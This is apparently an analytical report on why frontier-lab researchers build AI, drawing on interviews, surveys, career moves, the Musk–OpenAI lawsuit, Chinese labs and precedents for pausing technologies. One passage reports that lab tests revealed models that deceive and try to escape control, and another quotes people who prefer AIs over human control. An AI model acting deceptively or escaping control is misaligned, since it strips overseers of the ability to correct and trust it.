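### Jasmine Sun's conversations with lab researchers

Jasmine Sun asked researchers at frontier labs why they build AI. She spoke with each of them off the record for about an hour, asking for their broadest views on AI and how hopeful they were. Some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers. Qureshi recorded her account of these conversations on 4 June 2026.

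Sun asked each of them what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old. She meant someone from an ordinary American state who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI, and she excluded brilliant young programmers. Almost everyone said they had no idea. They expected few jobs to be left for such a person and called it a scary time. Libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics gave much the same answer.

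The question about a B student in Ohio was clever because researchers had to apply their forecasts to someone with no shares in an AI company and no say in what it does. Lab researchers probably also have fewer practised answers about such a person than about curing cancer. The replies are fairly good evidence that many of them sincerely expect their work to hurt ordinary people, at least for some years, but they don't show why the researchers continue.

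Sun asked researchers directly why they continue this work and whether continuing felt dissonant. She told 80,000 Hours that she thought the most common reason was the hope of a much better world after a difficult transition. Researchers described an end to disease, very cheap goods, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) that would free people from demeaning jobs. The next most common reason was the belief that somebody would build AGI anyway, which some combined with a hope of making the result safer or a wish for a financial stake. The rarest view was indifference to whether people stay in charge, or a preference that they don't.

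The more common reasons are also, roughly, the more respectable ones. Curing disease is easier to admit to than wanting money, which is easier to admit to than preferring machines to people. Some of the difference in frequency could therefore come from what people were willing to tell a journalist, even off the record, particularly when the journalist was also a friend. Asking people whether their work feels dissonant also invites them to defend it, and the defence they give may not be why they took the job.

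The researchers' hopes can be sincere and still be a poor guide to what other people want. Sun points out that universal basic income is unpopular with the American public, because most Americans want to work, and that many people don't want to live forever. A researcher who builds AI to give everyone endless leisure may be trying to help, but has probably not asked people whether they want it.

Sun calls the rarest views "successionist-lite", and gives two examples. At a conference workshop, a man told her that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, but his own worry was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" By monkeys he meant people, and he thought superintelligent AIs would be more deserving. On a walk, another influential man imagined people without work, wearing headsets and happily watching entertainment that AI made for them. When Sun asked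 whether anyone wanted that world, he said he was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with one another in 1,000 years than in what happened to humans next year.

The first man wanted people to lose control. The second only found people's fate less interesting, so it would be unfair to call him an advocate of replacing humanity. Sun describes both as prominent in the AI community but does not say whether either worked at a lab. She heard their remarks in casual conversation, outside her hour-long interviews. The remarks show only that such views exist among influential people.

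All of this is journalism, and Sun presents it that way. She has published no sample, transcripts or coding that would let someone check how often she heard each reason, because she had to promise not to in order to get access. Her findings are much more useful for showing the range of reasons lab researchers give in private than for estimating how many people hold each one.

### Earlier interviews

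In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Three-quarters said at some point in the interview that humanity would eventually build something like AGI, and 22% said it never would. Of those who expected it, about a third thought it might come within 50 years. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

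Gates didn't ask these researchers why they were building advanced AI, and many didn't think they were. Gates did ask some whether they would like to work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Others said that they had different priorities and skills, that it wasn't their problem, or that they would first need to see examples of the danger in existing systems. Many assumed that companies, governments or society would deal with it. So people can contribute to a technology they consider risky without any theory of why this is right, simply because they think safety is someone else's job, and none of the five positions in the debate quite describes them.

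Of 58 participants whom Gates asked, 24 said they had changed their minds about something during the interview. When Gates followed up five or six months later, about half reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work as a result. Gates partly intended this, hoping to interest researchers in alignment. But it also means that interview answers may not reflect views participants already held. A lab researcher who had never wondered whether the work was justified might well invent a reason when Sun asked.

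In 2024 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published interviews with 17 safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. The interviews show how much people who worry about AI disagree with one another. But the experts were chosen for their work on safety, so these interviews can't replace interviews with the people who make models more capable.

### What published researchers expect and want

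The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned researchers with papers at leading AI venues since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its latest results, published in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so the results don't reflect anything they have since learned from working with coding agents.

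AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. It kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The typical researcher gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

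Survey answers depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date with a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines able to do every task. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the gap is hard to explain except by how people respond to the two questions. If researchers' answers vary this much on a subject they know well, their answers to a single survey question about their own motives would deserve little trust.

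The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The average was about 18%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. If everyone below 10% averaged 3%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 14%, the remaining quarter would have averaged about 51%.

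A 10% chance of catastrophe is thus an ordinary estimate among published AI researchers, as Sun found it to be in the labs. Lab staff who give such figures are not unusually gloomy. Hubinger's estimate is still more alarming than this comparison suggests, because it was for AI killing everyone within ten years. AI Impacts set no such deadline and included outcomes that people would survive. The academics in Field's interviews may also have less in common with lab staff than their similar estimates suggest, since someone can doubt that AI will improve itself explosively and still fear what it does over a century.

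Most researchers didn't favour a slowdown, even though many feared disaster. When asked which worldwide pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the present one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. 51% of those who gave risk estimates put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and 63% of those asked about pace didn't prefer a slower one. If the two groups are similar, at least 14% of researchers held both views. So people can worry seriously and still want to carry on, even when they have no job at a frontier lab to protect. They might think that the benefits justify the risk or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it, but AI Impacts didn't ask which.

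Opinion may have shifted since 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that in a Cybernews poll of 103 authors of AI papers in early October 2026, nearly four in ten thought the development of the most advanced systems should slow down. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the poll was small, online and worded differently.

Researchers who consider catastrophe possible may spend little time thinking about it. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. If researchers think of a danger only when a survey mentions it,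 it probably plays little part in their decision to keep working on AI.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults in general. The experts' optimism makes it more believable that researchers who talk about benefiting humanity mean it.

### Who is missing

These surveys reveal little about frontier labs. AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, thinks it probably under-represents lab staff because it finds participants through conferences and journals, where the labs publish less and less.

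Other methods have the same difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Only nine of the 272 specialists in AI risk who took part worked at a frontier AI company, or 4% of those who gave their type of employer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research on how companies try to prevent harm from their AI, recommends that future research cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where speed and high stakes may produce pressures unlike those at older technology companies. It also finds that existing studies concentrate on a few roles, such as engineers and specialists in responsible AI.

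Interviewers would learn more about researchers' motives by asking about hypothetical choices, such as whether they would stop building more capable systems if an inspector confirmed that every rival had stopped, or whether they would let another lab make the next discovery. The answers wouldn't prove what researchers would actually do, but they would distinguish between motives that all lead to the same job today. Better access alone wouldn't reveal motives, because researchers can give a professor the same polished reason they give a journalist.

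The studies differ most in how many lab researchers they reached and how closely their questions came to motive.

| Study | Participants | Date | Subject | What it can show about motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 97 AI researchers, mostly from conference submissions | February–March 2022 | AGI, alignment and interest in safety work | Why some researchers left safety to others |
| FAR.AI | 17 AI safety experts | Published 2024 | How human-level AI might arrive and go wrong | Little, as it concerns people who work on safety |
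| AI Impacts | 1,580 published researchers, probably few from frontier labs | December 2024 | Dates, risks and preferred pace | That fear of catastrophe often goes with no wish to slow down |
| Anthropic's staff study | 132 employees, 53 of them also interviewed | August 2025 | How staff use Claude | Which work they enjoy or hand over, but not why they build AI |
| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers, 7 at frontier labs and 4 who had left | August–September 2025 | Automated AI research and its risks | That lab researchers discuss the danger openly; their answers on motive are unpublished |
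| Sun, on 80,000 Hours | Lab researchers, number unpublished | Described in June 2026 | Hopes, fears and reasons for building AI | The range of reasons people give in private, but not how common each is |

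## How far pay, status and lab culture explain the work

Researchers' careers provide evidence about why they build AI, which their own accounts can't establish alone. What a person gives up to join a lab, and what makes them leave, can support or undermine the reason they give for working there.

### What each motive predicts

The motives that come up most often are belief in a lab's mission, money, status, and the beliefs of friends and colleagues. Each would likely lead to a somewhat different career.

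| Main motive | Who joins | What makes them move | Who stays | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | People who could earn more elsewhere | Another lab looks more likely to do good | Those who think the lab keeps its promises, even once they are rich | Those who lose faith in the lab, even if it costs them shares |
| Money | Whoever gets the best offer | A better offer | Those with shares they can't yet sell | Those who have sold |
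| Status | People who want credit for important models | More computing power, a bigger role or a stronger team | Those whose ideas get into the next model | Those whose lab or project falls behind |
| Peer belief | People whose friends and teachers admire the lab | Colleagues move | Those who rarely meet anyone who thinks the work is wrong | Those whose friends change their minds |

Most people have several of these motives, and many career moves are consistent with all of them. The informative cases are those where the motives conflict. For example, Coxon resigned two months before his shares would vest, when someone working mainly for money would have waited.

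### Pay and movement between labs

Standout researchers received packages worth $5 million or more a year in early 2025, according to Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI. A technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The $100 million packages that Sun mentioned in 2026 are 20 times that $5 million, though some may cover several years. Scarcity explains why labs offer so much, but not why researchers accept, since someone on $5 million a year can turn down a raise without hardship.

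In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described a series of prominent moves between AI labs. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Meta had spent heavily on researchers for its superintelligence team, but several soon left, some for OpenAI. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, saying the co-founder role was taking a toll on her health. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

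The departures from Meta suggest that high pay alone doesn't keep people, though they may have expected to earn even more from OpenAI's shares. Status doesn't explain Weng's move well, because a co-founder usually has more prestige than an employee of a larger company. If missions decided most moves, people would mainly leave less careful labs for more careful ones. Jumper's move might fit that pattern, but Shazeer, Weng and some of Meta's recruits went to OpenAI, which Leike and Kokotajlo had left because they distrusted its approach to safety. These are a few famous cases, and nobody seems to have published a count of all the moves.

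Top researchers also say they want computing power, influence over what gets built, and the freedom to use their preferred methods. All three bring status, but a scientist who hopes to cure a disease with AI needs them as much as one who hopes to be famous.

A large offer may partly pay for what the new employee knows about a rival. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company, alleging that it extracted confidential information from job applicants. Musk's xAI made a similar complaint about data centre secrets. A court dismissed that case twice, and xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

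Stock market listings may soon provide a better test of whether money keeps researchers at AI companies. In May, the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* described OpenAI as openly preparing to list its shares at the end of 2026. Axios found that some researchers want equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before a listing. If many employees leave as soon as they can sell, money was probably keeping them there. Those who stay once they no longer need a salary probably have other reasons, although some may only be waiting for more shares.

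### Hiring people who believe in the mission

A source told Axios that Amodei was worried about new staff joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* collected mocking replies and quoted the engineer Gergely Orosz, who pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab. Joining Anthropic is therefore poor evidence of motive, because the job offers both high pay and a mission that many researchers admire. Someone who left OpenAI in 2021 to help start Anthropic took a much bigger financial risk than someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic today.

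Anthropic reportedly uses culture interviews to find out whether candidates fear the technology enough, a practice critics call cult-like. But candidates can guess what the interviewer hopes to hear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the applicants come mainly for the mission, and the other half come mainly for money but have read Amodei's essays. If interviewers pass 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, only 57% of those who pass would be there mainly for the mission, up from 50% of applicants.

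Hiring interviews may have a larger effect on what the staff believe. Labs turn away applicants who see no danger, and people who think nobody should build these systems rarely apply. A new employee then finds that almost every colleague considers the work both dangerous and justified, and may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

The Brookings commentary urges staff to resist hiring only "true believers", who would be less critical. It also argues that employees have less incentive than executives to maximise the value of company stock, but this argument is weaker now that so many employees own stock worth millions.

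Knowing that someone seeks status doesn't tell us much about what they will build, because it depends on whom they want to impress. Sun told 80,000 Hours about "vice signalling" among start-ups, where it is cool to seem reckless. One of these start-ups, Cluely, uses the slogan "Cheat on everything". But she thinks safety work has quite a lot of status among technical researchers, partly because pioneers such as Hinton take it seriously.

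### A stake as protection from the "permanent underclass"

Sun explained the idea of a permanent underclass to the political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* People without wealth can earn a living because employers need them. If AI could do every job better and more cheaply, the rich would rent machines instead. Owners would keep getting richer, and nobody else could earn enough to become an owner, so each family would stay in the class it was in when AI caught up with people.

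Sun treats the phrase as partly a joke, but the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect AI to increase inequality by default. Wealth doesn't seem to remove the worry. A financial adviser told Axios that even engineers with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their lucrative careers ended.

Sun's best example of the underclass belief affecting careers comes from a friend, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley. She said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI labs, and had chosen dissertation research that would help them get hired. The belief could make this sensible. Two more years at university are about 6% of a 35-year career, but if a student expects wages to collapse in five years, they are 40% of the time left to earn. Shares also become more attractive than salary, because they could still pay out after wages collapsed.

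This is one student's account of one cohort, and Sun doesn't say how large it was. The students may have left because the pay was high, or because universities can't afford the computing power that frontier research needs. Sun accepts that "people like money", but thinks the number of people moving to a few labs needs a further explanation. She has also seen independent writers and policy advocates take jobs at the labs, and a shortage of computing power can't explain their decisions.

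A stake in a lab would protect its owner only if AI took most jobs while people stayed in control, the courts still protected property, and the lab survived. The shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone and unnecessary if wages held up, and a government facing mass unemployment might tax them heavily. Someone who only wanted insurance would do better to own shares in many AI companies. Once the labs are publicly traded, anyone with savings can do that, so fear of falling into an underclass should become a weaker reason to work at one, though a lab salary would still buy more shares than most salaries would.

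The belief could easily be wrong, but a false belief can still be the reason someone took a job. Sun thinks people in AI overestimate how quickly it will take other jobs because the job they know best is programming. A model can learn from huge amounts of public code, nearly everything it needs to know about a project is on the computer, and a test shows at once whether the code runs. Much of the work in other jobs depends on persuading people, going to places, or knowing things that nobody has written down.

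### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Greg Brockman evidently wanted independence as well as wealth. In private writing that came out in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, he asked what would take him to $1 billion and wondered in his journal when he would "be free and truly own my destiny" (The Ringer, 2026).

The two sides argued most about Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017. Talks about creating a for-profit company had failed that September because, according to OpenAI, Musk demanded complete control. Musk then wanted Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

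The judge quoted this note in January 2026 when she allowed Musk's fraud claim to go to trial (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). Two months before Brockman wrote it, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, had told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit. Musk's lawyer said there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had given "knowingly false assurances" to enrich themselves. OpenAI says the note shows the opposite because Brockman recognised that the promise would be dishonest and never made it.

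OpenAI's reading fits that sentence better, because Brockman is explaining why he mustn't make the promise. But he also expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had hidden from him that they still wanted a for-profit company. OpenAI says their preference was no secret, but Brockman seems to have feared otherwise. He added that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, which he called "pretty morally bankrupt". The remark suggests that he had moral qualms, but not that he acted on them. OpenAI points out that it never removed Musk, who quit in February 2018 and, by its account, supported its plan to raise billions.

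The notes contain other motives that neither side had much reason to stress. Musk had said nobody would give a charity as much money as OpenAI needed. Brockman wrote that if they raised it, they would show they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". He also wrote that he and Sutskever wanted to "get back to work", which suggests he enjoyed the research more than the negotiations.

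Brockman judged Musk's sincerity by how he used his money. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman asked, why wouldn't he risk his own money on it instead of saving it for Mars? The same question applies to Brockman, who told the court that he had not personally invested any money in OpenAI (Newsday, 2026). Musk's lawyer asked him why he hadn't donated most of his nearly $30 billion to OpenAI's foundation.

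OpenAI also published an extract from notes of a September 2017 call, in which Musk says that while changing the nonprofit into some kind of company they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Founders rarely leave a record of discussing how their reasons should look to others. But OpenAI selected the extract, and a person can care about how their reasons look and still mean them. OpenAI claims that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI, but it published no notes to support this.

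After the verdict, Musk insisted that his opponents had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", while OpenAI's lawyer called his case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The court had been expected to decide whether the founders' messages with Musk created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman broke it (Fortune, 2026), but it ruled on neither question because Musk had sued too late.

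### How a community comes to share its beliefs

Money and status don't explain why so many lab researchers fear what they are building. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors trace that fear to a community with its own ways of producing knowledge. It combines people interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), longtermism (giving great weight to the far future) and existential risk. The researchers studied four activities that hold it together:

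1. Web forums and careers advice bring in newcomers and direct them towards jobs.
2. Forecasts of AI progress give members shared expectations about what is coming and when.
3. Safety research turns their moral concerns into technical problems.
4. Prize competitions reward people for working on questions the community cares about.

Each activity supports the others. A forecast that AGI is near makes a career in safety seem urgent, and people in that career write papers that the forums discuss. Ahmed and her co-authors imagine a student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and later builds language models at a company because she wants to reduce the risks. Zershaaneh Qureshi described similar people to Sun, saying that 80,000 Hours sees many who are attracted to jobs at AI companies because they genuinely want to influence the technology for the better.

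A belief can spread through friends, forums and prizes and still be true. Ahmed and her co-authors are right that it helps to understand a community before judging its claims, but the judgement still depends on evidence about AI. Fear of catastrophe is common outside this community. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of one at 10%, and most of the 1,580 respondents presumably have little to do with effective altruism. The account also explains why people go into safety research better than it explains why others work on making models more capable.

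In 2022 the community received generous grants from the FTX Future Fund, which closed after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and her co-authors found the community still thriving afterwards. That counts against the idea that its members were mainly motivated by money, though other donors remained and the labs were soon hiring many more people.

### What benchmarks reward

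Lab culture includes ideas about progress as well as beliefs about risk. Koch and Peterson (2024) explain how the field came to define progress in a way that favours ever-larger models. Their history of AI research up to 2021, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, draws on interviews, archives and computational analysis.

Until the late 1980s, researchers explored many theories of how a machine might think, and judged one another's work slowly and by several standards, as most scientists do. The results disappointed funders, and funding shrank. The US government then promoted benchmarking, in which researchers test their systems on the same examples and try to get the most accurate results. Funders could understand a score, and newcomers could quickly tell whether they had improved on earlier work.

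Benchmarking rewarded accuracy and gave little weight to whether anyone understood how a system worked. This suited deep learning, the method behind today's models, which benefited more than its rivals from large datasets and faster computers. After 2012, big technology companies, which had plenty of both, began to replace the government as the main outside influence on the field. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. It has been extremely productive, but it has crowded out other approaches and produced models that are hard to explain and use a lot of electricity.

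If career rewards and habit are enough to motivate the work, a researcher can build successor models without any view about AGI or humanity's future. Beating the best score on a benchmark earns respect and job offers, and each record becomes the next score to beat. People who have always measured progress this way may also see a year without improvement as a failure.

But scaling may have won mainly because it worked. Koch and Peterson admire its achievements and use them to argue that science can advance without the free exploration that scholars usually think it needs. The field has also changed since 2021. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that attention moved from scaling models to scaling reinforcement learning, then to agents. All of these use deep learning, so the field is still a monoculture in one sense, but researchers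 have had to change their methods quickly. Benchmarks also can't explain why someone like Hubinger chooses alignment, where the most important questions have no agreed score.

### Older laboratories

Anthropologists have investigated scientists' motives by spending months or years among them, but nobody appears to have done this in depth at a frontier lab. From the late 1980s, Diana Forsythe worked in laboratories that built expert systems, programs that followed rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. Engineers got the rules by interviewing specialists. In essays collected in *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), Forsythe observed that the engineers treated knowledge as something stored in one person's head and overlooked much of what people know through working together. They also tended to see building systems as their real work, and meetings and other social parts of the job as interruptions.

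Sun similarly complains that programmers judge every job by their own. But the laboratories Forsythe studied were small and made programs for narrow tasks, and their staff had little reason to expect that their work would make them rich or cause human extinction. People at frontier labs also talk constantly about what AI will do to society, so failing to notice the consequences doesn't explain why they keep building it.

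For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, did fieldwork among weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. Their work could more obviously kill millions than AI research could. Their politics varied, and many had joined for ordinary reasons such as interesting physics or good equipment. At the laboratory they came to believe that the purpose of nuclear weapons is to prevent anyone from using them. Secrecy brought the scientists closer together, and nuclear tests served partly as initiations, because designers earned their colleagues' trust when a device worked.

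Something similar could happen at an AI lab. A person might join for the pay or the computing power, hear every day that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier, and two years later give that as their reason for joining. Sun would then hear an honest but mistaken answer.

AI labs differ from the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in important ways. The US government ordered the weapons and would have decided whether to use them, whereas AI companies decide what to build and sell. Livermore's scientists hoped nobody would ever use their weapons, but AI labs want as many customers as possible. No weapons scientist could become a billionaire from shares in the laboratory. Nuclear tests also made the scientists more confident that they controlled the technology, while some tests at AI labs have revealed models that deceive and try to escape control.

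### The same work in China

Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026. He found that they build much the same kind of model as American labs, but that their researchers have far less to say about its effects on society. Many of the main contributors are students. Interconnected (2026), a blog whose author travelled with Lambert, reports that the students' internships last one or two years and give them the same access to data and computing as permanent staff. Their average age is in the mid-20s.

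Lambert thought these students were unusually willing to do dull work if it improved the final model. He had heard of American labs having to pay top researchers to stop complaining that a model left out their ideas. When he asked Chinese researchers about economic uncertainty or long-term risks, they were often simply confused. They saw their job as building the best model. Many also dismissed questions about the business side, which seems to obsess everyone he knows in America.

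Sun came back from China with similar impressions. She told Truex that people in the industry there had a much weaker sense of racing the United States than Americans have of racing China. She said most were fairly dismissive about safety, or saw it as a matter of obeying government rules. She pointed out that their labs have far less computing power, and that safety research may seem less urgent to companies behind the frontier.

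If researchers at Chinese labs can build similar systems with little talk of saving humanity and little fear of destroying it, neither is necessary. An interesting problem, a good job and a benchmark score to beat may be enough. But these labs mostly follow methods that others have shown to work. A mission may matter more to people attempting something that most experts consider impossible, as DeepMind's founders did in 2010.

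Lambert heard that many young Chinese researchers who once considered academic careers now plan to stay in industry, and that they move between labs about as often as Americans do. If this happens without Silicon Valley's jokes about a permanent underclass, the jokes can't fully explain the Berkeley students' choices. But Chinese workers have their own reasons to worry about money, and Sun notes that many white-collar workers in China are already unemployed.

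Foreign visitors may not hear what Chinese researchers think. Lambert first attributed the researchers' silence on social questions to humility, then corrected his post to say that they had grown up in a system that discourages such debates. One reader, who works at a lab he mentioned, replied that rivalry between Chinese labs is real and that people probably hadn't wanted to show it to a visitor. The reader also doubted that good engineering is enough to build superintelligence, and said it needs people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence".

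### Whether warnings of doom are marketing

Some critics say the labs talk about extinction and mass unemployment because a product that could end the world sounds extremely valuable. Truex made a mild version of this argument to Sun, saying that AI executives want their technology to seem godlike partly because they want high valuations.

Sun partly agrees. She told 80,000 Hours that for about the first five years, the labs were mainly addressing potential recruits and investors. An executive who cared little about safety might pretend to care a lot, because the best researchers care about it and wouldn't otherwise join. She thinks many of Altman's statements about safety arguably fit this pattern. She also mentions the promises Google made about an ethics board and military uses of AI when it bought DeepMind.

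But the warnings have made the labs unpopular. As Sun says, nobody likes Anthropic more because Amodei predicts a "white-collar bloodbath". She noticed that he and Altman toned down such language as their companies prepared to go public, and concluded that they must have meant it before. That inference is weak, because an executive who had exaggerated the danger to impress recruits would also change his tone for a new audience.

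Private statements are better evidence. Sun heard the same fears in private, and some people at labs and investment firms told her they wanted her to write about the risks because their employers wouldn't let them speak. A company that wanted such fears publicized would have little reason to silence its staff. In September 2026, when a share sale was expected, Altman agreed publicly that the labs needed to control the pace of frontier development. Established companies might welcome rules that kept out smaller rivals, but slower progress would also cost them money.

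Sun suggests checking whether people with no financial stake make the same claims. On cyberattacks and biological weapons, she finds plenty of outside experts who are just as worried as the labs. The labs' warnings about jobs have less outside support. As far as Truex can tell, most economists expect disruption but nothing like 40% permanent unemployment. Sun doesn't think this makes the warnings dishonest. She thinks executives may earnestly believe them and be wrong, because they have seen how well AI writes code and expect other work to be just as easy for it.

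## Whether the development could be stopped

An executive can sincerely fear AI and still build it if he thinks nobody could stop its development. Outsiders can test that belief more easily than his sincerity, because they can look at past attempts to hold back other technologies and at how OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026.

### What would count as evidence

Any test of the claim that AI development can't be stopped needs a time frame, as Luke Drago's objection implies. A two-week pause wouldn't refute the claim, since even Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible. A fairer question is whether people could keep AI below some level of ability for about ten years if enough governments and companies wanted to.

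The best evidence that AI development is not inevitable would be a technology that was feasible and promised its users quick money or power, but still went unused for decades. A series of bans that collapsed as soon as someone saw an advantage in breaking them would most strongly support the view that it is inevitable. Bans on things that hardly anyone wanted are weak evidence either way.

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has also looked for technologies that people could have pursued but didn't. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), its leader Katja Grace lists nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning among those that people have slowed or avoided. She also lists a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. Some children in a 1960s trial developed rheumatic fever, and from 1979 a rule by American regulators in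 effect blocked such vaccines for more than 25 years, without a treaty or any major effort to coordinate.

The list shows that people can neglect a valuable technology for a long time. But a vaccine mostly benefits the public, and lacking one doesn't make a country lose a war. Barnett and colleagues would say that none of these technologies offered the "quick, overwhelming" advantages they expect from AI. This list of refusals is also as selective as their list of simultaneous inventions, because neither shows how often restraint fails.

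### Genes, embryos and missiles

In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and banned a few. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year, and relaxed them later as the danger came to seem small.

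The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments held because few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public money, and nobody yet had a product to sell. It also lasted only months, and the researchers expected to resume the work. Frontier AI also has few laboratories, but they have customers, shareholders and their own money. Asilomar is therefore a poor precedent for giving up a technology, though a good one for slowing down while researchers study a danger.

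Restraint over human germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit, has lasted longer. Scientists at a 2015 summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and other scientists did not widely imitate him.

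One man with fairly ordinary equipment could break the norm against editing human embryos, but he couldn't start a race, because two edited babies gave China no advantage and parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually screen embryos instead. AI lacks this protection, since a lab that broke an agreement could be selling the result within weeks. Even the norm on embryos may be weakening, as American start-ups began raising money in 2025 for research towards edited babies.

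Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because they gave their owners real power. Scientific American reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, and cited agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Under the main treaty on these missiles, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them, with each side's inspectors watching the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

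Enemies can therefore limit a useful weapon for three decades. But missiles are large and easy to count, and both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither gave up much. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are a closer parallel. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Bomb fuel is hard to make, the plants that make it are hard to hide, and both superpowers pressed other countries not to build weapons.

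Advanced chips are scarce, as the material for nuclear weapons is. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and unlike a bomb it is useful to almost every business. An AI agreement would also have to restrain the leaders first, and nuclear diplomacy was much better at keeping other countries from getting weapons than at restraining the leading powers, which built tens of thousands of warheads.

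### What the labs stopped in 2026

Anthropic's main set of safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan explained that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop while competitors pressed ahead (Nolan, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

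Then, from the summer, the labs repeatedly stopped parts of their work.

| Lab | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given | Smaller training runs and tests |
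| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Other training, and sales |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | ChatGPT and sales to developers |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | Existing products |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | Smaller research projects, and sales |

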